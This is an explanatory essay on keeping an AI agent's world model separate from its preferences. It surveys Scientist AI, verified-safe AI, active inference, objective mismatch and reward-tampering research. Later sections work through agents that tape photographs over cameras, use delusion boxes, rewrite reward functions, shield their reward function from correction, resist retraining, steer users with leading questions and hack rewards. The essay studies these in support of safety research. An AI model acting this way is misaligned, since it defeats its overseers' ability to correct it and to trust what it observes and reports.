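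Suppose an AI agent proposes a software patch that would raise the predicted chance of a serious outage from 1% to 2%. The log-odds rise by 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the patch. The same threshold would block a patch that raised the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, because the log-odds would rise by 0.69, even though that patch adds only a hundredth as much risk. Bengio and colleagues clip extremely small probabilities before this calculation, so choosing the clipping point also means choosing which risks to ignore.

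Scientist AI appears to pass the test because operators can rewrite the description of harm without changing the predictor. But the safety argument also requires that training give enough weight to questions about the harm described. If operators add a new kind of harm that training hardly covered, the program will still run, but they will have less reason to trust its answers.

Preferences can also enter a forecast when publishing it changes the outcome. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money there. Either forecast can be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding code choose between such forecasts by explicit rules, for example by taking the one with the lower predicted harm. The choice can be inspected, but it means accuracy alone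 does not always determine what the system tells people.

Many critics of such proposals doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. Training might produce a network that has aims of its own and predicts accurately except where a false answer would serve them. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous here if deploying it, even with the safeguard, would raise the log-odds of harm above the designers' limit. Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors. The designers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is modest because training never rewards such coordination.

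They imagine a safeguard for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to fail. If each misjudgement has a probability of 0.01 and all are independent, the chance of the full set is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure depends on it completely. If one mistaken generalisation, such as treating flattery as harmless, produced all 10,000 errors, the chance would be 0.01. Neural networks reuse the same weights for many questions, so shared errors are a serious possibility, and the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of R.

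LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit that Bengio leads, calls the chance of a dangerous predictor extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The paper itself states that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. It suggests trying to refute the claim by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but the search can't prove that R is small even if it finds none.

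The evidence so far is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still being built. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a safeguard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design differ significantly from how leading models are normally trained. Developers would therefore have to match the capability of those models using a method that nobody has yet tried at that scale.

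### Proving that a plan meets a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the separation part of a formal guarantee. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can be a network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from the verifier.

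Unlike a reward or a preference distribution, the specification defines what is good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system must be able to satisfy it completely, leaving nothing further to optimise. A specification for the delivery robot might require the chance of hitting a person to be below one in a million per trip, and any plan that met this limit would pass.

People can change the specification without changing the world model, although the verifier then has to run again. As with successor features, the specification can only refer to what the model represents. For example, a model that tracks only positions and speeds can support a rule against collisions but not one against frightening people, which requires a model of how people react.

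People are the hardest part of the world to model, so one suggestion is to have the world model list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier then checks the plan against every item on the list. This could support a guarantee that a delivery robot never hits anyone, but not that its parcel arrives, because the recipient might not open the door.

The real world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues' first answer to this objection is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but if ε is 0.001, the lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, so the guarantee can quickly become too weak to use.

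They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because such a system needs to predict well only along the plan it has chosen, and its knowledge may be in a form no verifier can use. Checking each proposed plan separately would reduce the first problem, since the proof would not have to cover everything the system might do. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't ensure that the model will be good enough.

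Engineers already work this way where they can describe the surroundings by hand, as with aircraft controllers and collision avoidance in robotics. For general-purpose AI, the 2024 paper offers a research agenda but no working system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a direction worth pursuing, but notes that they remain difficult to build. Where people can't write a world model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one might come from a network trained to weigh many possible theories, an approach Bengio also works on. The guarantee would then depend on how well that network had learned.

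## How are preferences set, and do they change what the agent learns?

Designers of active inference agents usually write the preference distribution by hand, but Torresan and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to how to do this or how the choice affects what the agent learns. The effect on learning matters for separating the world model from preferences because an agent's preferences influence where it goes, and it learns its world model from what happens there.

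### The designer's choices

One choice is between hard and soft goals. If the hard goal is being at the recipient's door, a policy that only gets the delivery robot to the right floor earns almost no credit, while a soft goal can give that policy partial credit.

Designers can also give the robot a different preference distribution for each step, which is called *goal shaping*. The robot might prefer the lobby at step one, the lift at step two, the third-floor corridor at step three and the door at step four. Without goal shaping, it prefers the door at every step and has to find its own way there. Torresan and colleagues compare soft goals to the frequent rewards of some reinforcement learning tasks, and hard goals to rare rewards.

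Agents that rely on a camera usually need preferences over observations instead of states. A common shortcut is to treat the reward from an existing reinforcement learning task as one more observation and give high rewards a high preferred probability. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, object that active inference is attractive partly because people can specify a goal without designing a reward function, and this shortcut gives that up.

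Their agents use a picture of the goal instead. Scoring a plan by comparing its predicted camera image with this picture pixel by pixel can make the agent seem far from the goal when it is close. For example, if the goal is behind a closed door, the view from in front of the door looks nothing like the picture, even though the agent only has to open the door. Predicting every pixel also takes a lot of computation.

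Mazzaglia and colleagues train a network to judge whether an image and a state belong together, using matching pairs and mismatched images from other moments and episodes. The agent evaluates a plan by predicting the states that would follow and using the network to score how well they match the goal image. On image-based tasks, these agents did notably better than active inference agents that reconstruct images, and nearly as well as reinforcement learning agents with hand-designed rewards. They could also reach a goal when the background differed from the one in the goal image.

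As with V-JEPA 2, an operator can change the goal by giving the agent a new picture. However, the matching network is part of the world model, so further training can change a plan's score even if the picture stays the same.

### Four kinds of agent on a small grid

Torresan and colleagues tested hard and soft goals, with and without goal shaping, on their three-by-three grid. For the soft goals, the preferred probability of a tile depended on how many moves it was from the target. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes of five steps. The agents always knew which tile they were on, and moves never failed, but they had to learn where each move led. Of the 256 policies, six were successful, and each combined two moves down with two moves right.

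| | Soft goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate targets | Slower to learn; some agents still failed in several episodes after episode 17 | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from episode 8 |
| One final target | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes | Smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes |

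Among the agents with one final target, those with soft goals spent 15% of their time on the goal tile, and those with hard goals spent 14.2%. An agent that succeeds in every episode spends 20% of its time there, so these figures would correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With only ten agents of each kind, that difference is too small to show that soft goals are better.

The agents with intermediate targets had an advantage because the designers had given them the route. Their preferences therefore contained knowledge about the layout of the grid, which would normally belong in the world model. If someone blocked the route, an operator would have to rewrite the preferences, even though the destination had not changed.

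### Why failing policies scored well

Among agents with one final target, some policies that fail still get good scores. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to risk, the largest part of the score. Risk can be low when an agent doesn't know where a policy leads, because a forecast spread over many tiles overlaps with almost any preference.

For example, suppose a hard goal gives the goal tile a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. An experienced agent knows that a correct policy passes through three other tiles before reaching the goal. Each of those three steps has a risk of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, and the last has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.90. If the agent can't predict where another policy leads and gives all nine tiles equal probability at every step, the risk is 1.91 nats per step and 7.62 in total, so the unfamiliar policy scores better.

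| Total risk over four steps (nats) | Known correct policy | Unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goal, one final target | 13.90 | 7.62 |
| Soft goal, one final target | 9.26 | 2.47 |
| Hard goals, intermediate targets | 0.33 | 7.62 |

Under the soft goal in this example, a tile's probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each move between it and the goal. The unfamiliar policy's lead grows slightly with this goal, from 6.28 to 6.79 nats, although Torresan and colleagues suggest that softer goals can limit the problem. Intermediate targets solve the problem for hard goals because the correct policy matches the preference at every step.

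They don't solve it for soft goals. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so the forecast for a familiar policy puts all its probability on one tile and can never match a preference spread over several. In the experiment, the risks of all the policies settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear difference between those that reached the goal and those that didn't.

Variational free energy, which was high for unfamiliar policies, partly compensated for these errors. The errors were also useful, because agents that tried an unfamiliar policy learned where it led. In some agents, the probabilities of the failing policies began to fall at about episode 160.

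### Separate storage, shared data

Agents with intermediate targets settled on one of the six correct routes, while agents with one final target made more mistakes but eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues compared the agents' learned transition tables with the true ones and found that the agents with one final target had learned more about where moves led.

All the agents stored their preferences separately from their transition tables and learned the tables with the same rule. Their world models differed because their preferences led them to different tiles. Storing preferences separately therefore does not guarantee that they won't affect what an agent learns. If the delivery robot's preferences make it always take the ramp, its record for the lift stays at seven successes in eight calls, even if the lift has since broken down. An operator who then sends the robot to a floor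 without a ramp will get a plan based on that old record.

The novelty term encourages the agent to gather data that its goal doesn't require, but in this experiment the total score depended mostly on risk. Engineers can also collect data before the agent has a task, as Sekar and colleagues did, so that a later preference cannot affect the data the model learns from.

Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents that have learned more routes might cope better when one is blocked, but they didn't block any routes to test this. Their environment had only nine tiles and no obstacles, the agent always knew its position, and they tested only preferences over states. The success rates may not carry over to a real building, where designers may be unable to write out a route in advance.

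The effect on the data is more general. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports it with neural networks. Agents that learn while pursuing a reward gather most of their data on the way to the goal and leave much of the state space unexplored. In a simulated task where a cart has to balance a pole, models trained on such data became increasingly inaccurate elsewhere in the state space as training continued.

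### Better predictions without better plans

Lambert and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, *objective mismatch*. Engineers train a world model to predict accurately, then use it to earn reward, assuming that better predictions lead to better plans. To test this assumption, the team compared 1,000 models for the pole-balancing task and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher probability to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear relationship between reward and the probability models assigned to data from across the whole state space.

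They also altered a trained pole-balancing model to make it plan badly without predicting worse. Changing only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, reduced the reward from 176 to 98, while its predictions on the validation data improved slightly.

This is because a planner depends on some predictions much more than others. Suppose the delivery robot predicts ten events, including success by lift (truly 0.7) and success by ramp (truly 0.95). One model underestimates every probability by 0.1. It still ranks the ramp above the lift, so the robot chooses correctly. A second model is right about nine events but gives the ramp only 0.69. Its average error is 0.026, about a quarter of the first model's, but the robot chooses the lift.

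*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. Prediction error is an average over the training data, but a plan's quality depends on the states the planner visits. The paper proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans considered limits how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best one.

The same problem appeared in recent tests of models that predict a compressed summary of the next camera image, as LeCun proposed. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training one such model, LeWorldModel, and measured how well it planned after each pass through the data. In a simulated block-pushing task, they also looked separately at trials where the block started in a place rare in the training data.

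| Extra passes through the data | Change in prediction error | Planning success | Success from rare starting places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first pass improved both prediction and planning. After that, predictions kept improving but planning did not, and the correlation between them across 15 versions of the model was −0.010. Planning still had room to improve, since success from rare starting places was well below 100%. In a second task, moving through a doorway between two rooms, prediction error fell by 93% and planning success fell by 0.7 percentage points. Cheung and He warn that their tests can't reliably detect differences smaller than about four to seven points, so they may have missed a slight improvement in planning.

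The results also show how sparse data affect planning. Before the extra training, the model predicted less accurately when the block started in a rare place, and the planning success rate was about 18 points lower than from common places (uncertainty range 2 to 39 points). Giving rare places more weight in training did not detectably improve planning, so an operator may not be able to fix poor coverage just by reusing the same recordings.

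*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on the two-room task. The versions that predicted better also planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, which could explain the result instead.

A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), examines why planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It concludes that the model already had the information it needed, and that the problem was the objective the planner used to score plans. If so, training the world model further wouldn't have helped.

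Training the model with the goal in mind can reduce objective mismatch. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data close to an expert's path, and their agents learned to balance the pole from fewer examples. The method requires knowing a good path in advance, and planning got worse when all the training data lay too close to it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, and can't be if its capacity is limited, so accuracy where the task needs it may be enough.

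That is good advice for a fixed task, but it makes the world model depend on the preference, as in MuZero. A robot that models the ramp well and everything else poorly has to relearn much of the building when its destination changes.

### Preferences from the agent's own experience

Designers can also let the agent learn its preferences. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built Pepper, an agent that comes to prefer what it usually encounters. They first trained its world model and froze the weights. The agent then started with equal preferences for everything. After each episode, it added to its counts for the states or rewards it had encountered, and it more strongly preferred those with higher counts.

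In an unchanging grid world, the agents settled into a small area and repeated similar paths. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored more. When it changed at every step, they again repeated similar paths and headed for one of two favourite locations. In a three-dimensional room whose floor kept changing, agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

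Suppose the delivery robot learned its preference in this way, starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 100 deliveries by lift, with 70 successes, its preferred probability of success would be 71/102, or about 0.70. The lift would then have almost no risk, because its forecast probability of success is also 0.7. The ramp, with a 0.95 chance of success, would have a risk of 0.205 nats. If the options were otherwise equal, the robot would keep using the lift because its learned preference would closely match the lift's 30% failure rate.

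This robot still stores two distributions. Its forecast varies by policy, while its preference is the same for all policies, and an operator can reset the preference counts without changing the world model. But the robot now learns both distributions from the same source. Ten consecutive failed deliveries would lower its preference for successful delivery as well as the probability it assigns to it, so the preference fails the earlier test for behaving like a desire. The preference still guides action, much as a habit does, but it contains no independent information about what ought to happen.

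Pepper ties preferences even more closely to the world model. When the agent learns preferences over states, the published algorithm counts states drawn from the world model's predictions, which the model makes before taking the latest observation into account. A mistaken prediction can therefore become part of the preference.

This may be reasonable for an animal, since the conditions it usually encounters are ones it has survived, but it is a poor way to specify a machine's task. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes away designers' main means of controlling the agent, and they advise against using it for autonomous vehicles. They say people would have to supervise the learning of precise preferences where control matters. For example, if the delivery robot's designers started it with 9,000 imaginary successes and 1,000 imaginary failures, its preference would still be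 about 0.898 after the same 100 deliveries.

### Preferences from other people

In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) derive the agent's preference from an expert at the task. A network trained on 5,000 pairs of successive observations learns what the expert tends to observe next in each situation, and the agent prefers to observe the same.

This helps in tasks where the agent must first move away from the goal. In one standard test, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A preference for the hilltop at every step penalises that move, and agents with that preference learned little. Agents that took their preferences from experts learned the task. They did about as well as agents that copied the expert's actions, although copying worked better in the pole-balancing task.

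The expert's records reflect both what the expert wanted and how the car responded. Because the learned preference is effectively a forecast of how the expert would drive the old car, it still favours backing up first if engineers fit a stronger motor, even though the agent could now drive straight to the top. In their main version, Shin and colleagues also used the expert runs to help train the agent's world model, so the preference and the world model shared some data.

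In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent should infer other agents' world models, which they take to include preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. Like the robot that had to intercept a moving target, such an agent could keep its own forecast and preference separate by revising only its estimate of what a person wants. But it is difficult to infer what people want from what they do, and nobody has yet built such an agent. Da Costa and colleagues add that understanding others doesn't make an agent benevolent, since it could use the same knowledge to manipulate them.

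Their measure of well-being also fails for the patient who wants to recover but expects not to. They define a person's well-being as the log probability of the person's observations under that person's own world model. If the patient's model assigns recovery a probability of 0.1, recovery scores −2.30 and continued illness −0.11, so a helper using this measure would prefer the patient to stay ill. To avoid this, the helper would have to infer separate distributions for what the patient expects and what the patient wants.

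## Can an agent satisfy its preferences and still fail its designers?

An agent can keep its world model and its preference distribution fully separate and still do something its designers would hate, because separation doesn't ensure that the specified preferences match what the designers wanted. Preferences over camera images are especially easy to get wrong, because designers specify how the image should look when they care about the state of the room it shows.

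### A photograph over the lens

Suppose a cleaning robot has a preference of 0.95 for its camera reading "tidy" and 0.05 for "untidy". Its world model is accurate, and it has two policies to choose from. If it cleans, the room ends up tidy with probability 0.8, and the camera reports the result correctly. If it tapes a photograph of a tidy room over the lens, the camera reads "tidy" with probability 0.95, because glare occasionally spoils the picture. The risks are:

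cleaning: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.140 nats

photograph: 0.95 ln(0.95/0.95) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) = 0 nats

A robot that minimises risk will therefore cover its lens. Every number in its world model is correct, although an onlooker might suspect a wrong prediction.

The designers can instead define the same preference over the room. If the robot spends its time on the lens, the room still has a 0.1 chance of being tidy, perhaps because somebody else cleans it.

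| | Chance of a "tidy" reading | Chance that the room is tidy | Risk over readings | Risk over the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Cover the lens | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.38 |

Expected free energy also includes ambiguity, which happens to favor cleaning here even with the original preference. The glare makes the covered camera's readings unpredictable, which adds 0.199 nats to the photograph's score, so cleaning wins with the lower score, 0.140 to 0.199. But a better photograph that produced a "tidy" reading every time would have a risk of 0.051 and no ambiguity, so the robot would cover its lens.

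Stating the preference over the room works only if the world model has a state that tracks the room even when the camera doesn't. Suppose the model has just two states, tidy and untidy, and a table A that treats the camera as 99% accurate. The robot gives "tidy" a probability of 0.1, then tapes the photograph over the lens. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.92 after one reading and to 0.999 after two. Because the robot learns its transition table from the states it infers, it will learn to predict that taping a photograph to the lens tidies the room. To avoid this, the model needs a separate variable for whether something is covering the lens.

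The preference also has to refer to the state that tracks the room, which is difficult when the states are codes that a neural network has learned.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a general version of the photograph example. It places a *delusion box* between an agent and its environment. Every observation passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that controls how the box alters the observations. The paper considers four idealised agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed.

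| Agent | What earns a high score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching the goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces an easily predicted sequence |
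| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out false explanations of the environment | Avoids using it constantly |

The reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is 0.83 for an agent that expects 0.8 without the box and 0.56 for one that expects 0.2, so weaker evidence is enough for an agent that performs worse.

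The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because observations produced by its own program teach it nothing about its surroundings. The flickering photograph's ambiguity made it less attractive for a similar reason. But an agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to clean anything, and once designers add a preference for "tidy" readings, the agent can prefer a good enough photograph despite the lost information.

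These results are about agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present most of them as arguments, not full proofs. But the weakness they identify doesn't depend on computing power. If a score depends only on observations, anything that controls the observations also controls the score.

### Scoring the state of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the states in that model.

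In one of his examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

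In the example, a false view no longer raises the agent's score, and an accurate view helps the agent earn it. Hibbard notes that an accurate view can stop helping in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to watch. A cleaning robot in that situation would neither gain nor lose anything by covering its lens.

Hibbard bases his case on two examples. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports it with the more general argument that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the actual state of the environment, rather than on its altered observations.

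Designers must write the utility function before they know what the learned model will contain. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent look for a matching structure in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. A false match could be worse. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

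### Changing the reward instead of the room

An agent might also change the rule that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *reward function tampering*, which changes the rule, from *RF-input tampering*, which changes the information the rule receives. The photograph is an example of RF-input tampering. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent can similarly tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

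They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs that mark the agent's decisions and rewards and use arrows to connect causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward. Even when such a path exists, the incentive may not.

One example of reward function tampering uses a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct the reward function by visiting the user. It can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

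| How the agent scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| With whatever reward function is in force at each future step | Makes both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both |
| With its current reward function, anticipating that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, then collects rocks |
| With its current reward function, as if no change could alter its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles, and collects diamonds |

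The difference is in the sum that each agent maximises:

standard agent: total of R(future state, reward function at that time)

current-function agent: total of R(future state, reward function now)

In the standard sum, a reward function that assigns higher rewards raises the total even if the states stay the same. In the other sum, a later change to the function has no direct effect, because the agent scores every future state with its current function.

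An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function still has an indirect reason to care about them. If the user corrects the function, the agent will later collect diamonds, which its current function penalises. It therefore protects the current function, even though that function is wrong. Designers may want this protection against accidents, but not against their own corrections. The agent that ignores changes accepts the correction because it plans as if its later actions will still serve the current function.

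Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions behind these results. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state, not on which reward function is in force later. For an agent that anticipates changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. These conditions can fail, for instance if an agent rewrites its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

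A standard active inference agent looks most like the agent that ignores changes, because it scores fixed sequences of actions with its present C array. In sophisticated inference, the agent also models its own later choices, so it could have an incentive to protect C if its world model included the possibility of someone editing C.

The analysis also gives designers a reason to be careful with extra sensors. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, covering the lens deprives the agent of information it needs for planning. But if a separate camera grades the agent's work, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going. Hibbard's approach avoids this problem by feeding the agent's beliefs to the reward function, provided the function interprets them correctly.

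### When the model no longer contains the goal

That condition is hard to maintain if the world model keeps changing. Everitt and colleagues point out that two predictive models can represent the same belief differently. For example, one might list the probability of "tidy" first and another second.

Suppose the cleaning robot's C array is (0.95, 0.05), with "tidy" first. Engineers retrain the model, and the new version lists "untidy" first. Cleaning still has a 0.8 chance of success, but its forecast is now (0.2, 0.8), with a risk of 1.91. If the robot leaves the room alone, there is a 0.1 chance that it will be tidy anyway, so the forecast is (0.9, 0.1) and the risk is 0.02. The robot therefore leaves the mess, even though nobody has edited the C array and both forecasts are correct.

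Here the engineers can replace the numbers in C. An agent that anticipates changes could also avoid the problem by keeping its old model, so it may have an incentive to resist retraining.

Sometimes the new model has no equivalent of the old state. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

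De Blanc proposes mapping each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one, and each old state to a distribution over new ones. The method tests a pair of maps by translating a state from the new model to the old, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the prediction back. The translated prediction should match the new model's own prediction. The same test applies in the other direction and to predicted observations. The method measures each mismatch with KL divergence and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

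He tried this with an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then finds out that it has five. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched the right end in one model to the right end in the other, so the agent's goal remained the right end, as most people would expect. The middle cell of the new corridor had no clear counterpart and mapped to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half.

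Designers who carry a preference distribution over to a new world model must also decide whether to carry over probabilities or utilities. Suppose the old preference gave the right end 0.91 and each of the other three cells 0.03. If designers carry over the probabilities using de Blanc's map from old states to new ones, the right end keeps its 0.91 and the other four cells share the rest. If they instead convert the probabilities to utilities, carry those over and convert them back with a softmax, the right end gets 0.88, because there are now four other cells instead of three. With 100 cells, the softmax would give the right end only 0.23, even though the designers never decided that it mattered less.

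De Blanc acknowledges that the method is a starting point, describing it as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and it matches states by how they behave, which may not be what people care about. Suppose an old model has one state for "tidy" and a new one distinguishes toys on the shelf from toys in the bin. If the two new states produce similar sensor readings and respond similarly to the robot's actions, the method provides no basis for matching "tidy" to the shelf rather than the bin.

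Another option is to define the goal over observations, as AIXI does, since the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. Such a goal makes the photograph attractive to the agent. Preferences over states can avoid this problem, but they may no longer apply after the agent relearns its model. Hibbard's descriptions are a compromise, since the agent can match them again to each new model, although the match may change as the agent learns.

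### Would conflicting preferences help?

People fool themselves far less than they could, perhaps because they are often unsure what they want. According to an informal argument from 2026, an agent with conflicting or uncertain preferences may be harder to satisfy with a trick, because a trick that satisfies one preference will often violate another.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a second preference, of 0.95, for the resident saying that the room is tidy, and the resident looks around and answers honestly. Covering the lens then has a risk of 0 for the camera preference and 2.38 for the resident preference, an average of 1.19. Cleaning has a risk of 0.140 for both, so a robot that averages the two risks will clean.

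The result changes if the robot picks one of the two preferences at random for each decision, which is one way to model a conflicted agent. It covers the lens whenever it picks the camera preference, so the chance that it does this at least once in three decisions is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Averaging also fails if one trick can satisfy both preferences, for example if the resident is away and relies on the robot's camera. The protection therefore comes from a second measure that the robot can't easily fool, not from disagreement alone.

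Uncertainty can also help by giving an agent a reason to ask what its user wants. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents of this kind, which treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's feedback is reliable. Under their assumptions, the agent's only incentive regarding the feedback is to make it more informative, although that might include interrogating the user by force.

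The safeguard depends on how the agent interprets the feedback. Uncertainty about the utility function protects the designers only if the agent can't gain by choosing what it learns. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that an uncertain agent may try to shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. For example, a cleaning robot might ask the resident leading questions until the answers suggest that only the camera reading matters.

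### Wrong without any tampering

An agent can also fail its designers by pursuing a badly written goal exactly as written. Van Roy uses a three-state environment to show how small the mistake can be. In the version here, which uses illustrative numbers, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in a common state with a reward of 0. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal state with a reward of 20, and starts again. The cycle takes about 102 steps, so the true reward averages 19/102, or about 0.19, per step.

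The designers know that the intermediate state leads to the goal, so they mistakenly give it a reward of 1. Completing the cycle now earns an average of 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, at a true cost of 1 per step, the worst possible result.

Like the step-by-step targets in the small grid world, this reward puts a forecast into the preference, because the intermediate state is valuable only for what usually follows it. People can make the same mistake when they compare recordings of an agent's behaviour. Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which an agent learned its reward function from such comparisons. Climbing a ladder was a step towards getting a key, and the trained agent got stuck at the top of the ladder. One remedy is to add an estimate of the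 future reward after each recording ends to that recording's score. Training can then attribute part of people's approval to what they expect to happen next.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unwanted result of rewards in commercial language models. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% and mentions of "gremlin" rose 52% after that release.

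OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. The signal gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors than to equivalent answers without them, so the models improved their scores by adding creatures. The models did not change the reward signal, so this was not tampering. Because the reward itself favoured the creatures, the habit also did not begin as goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the trained system learns a different goal.

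The strongest published evidence for this explanation is that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Relative to traffic, the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. The remaining third of mentions appeared in answers to users who had not selected that personality. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes how this could happen: OpenAI used answers from the trained models to fine-tune new ones, so the habit spread beyond the setting where the reward applied.

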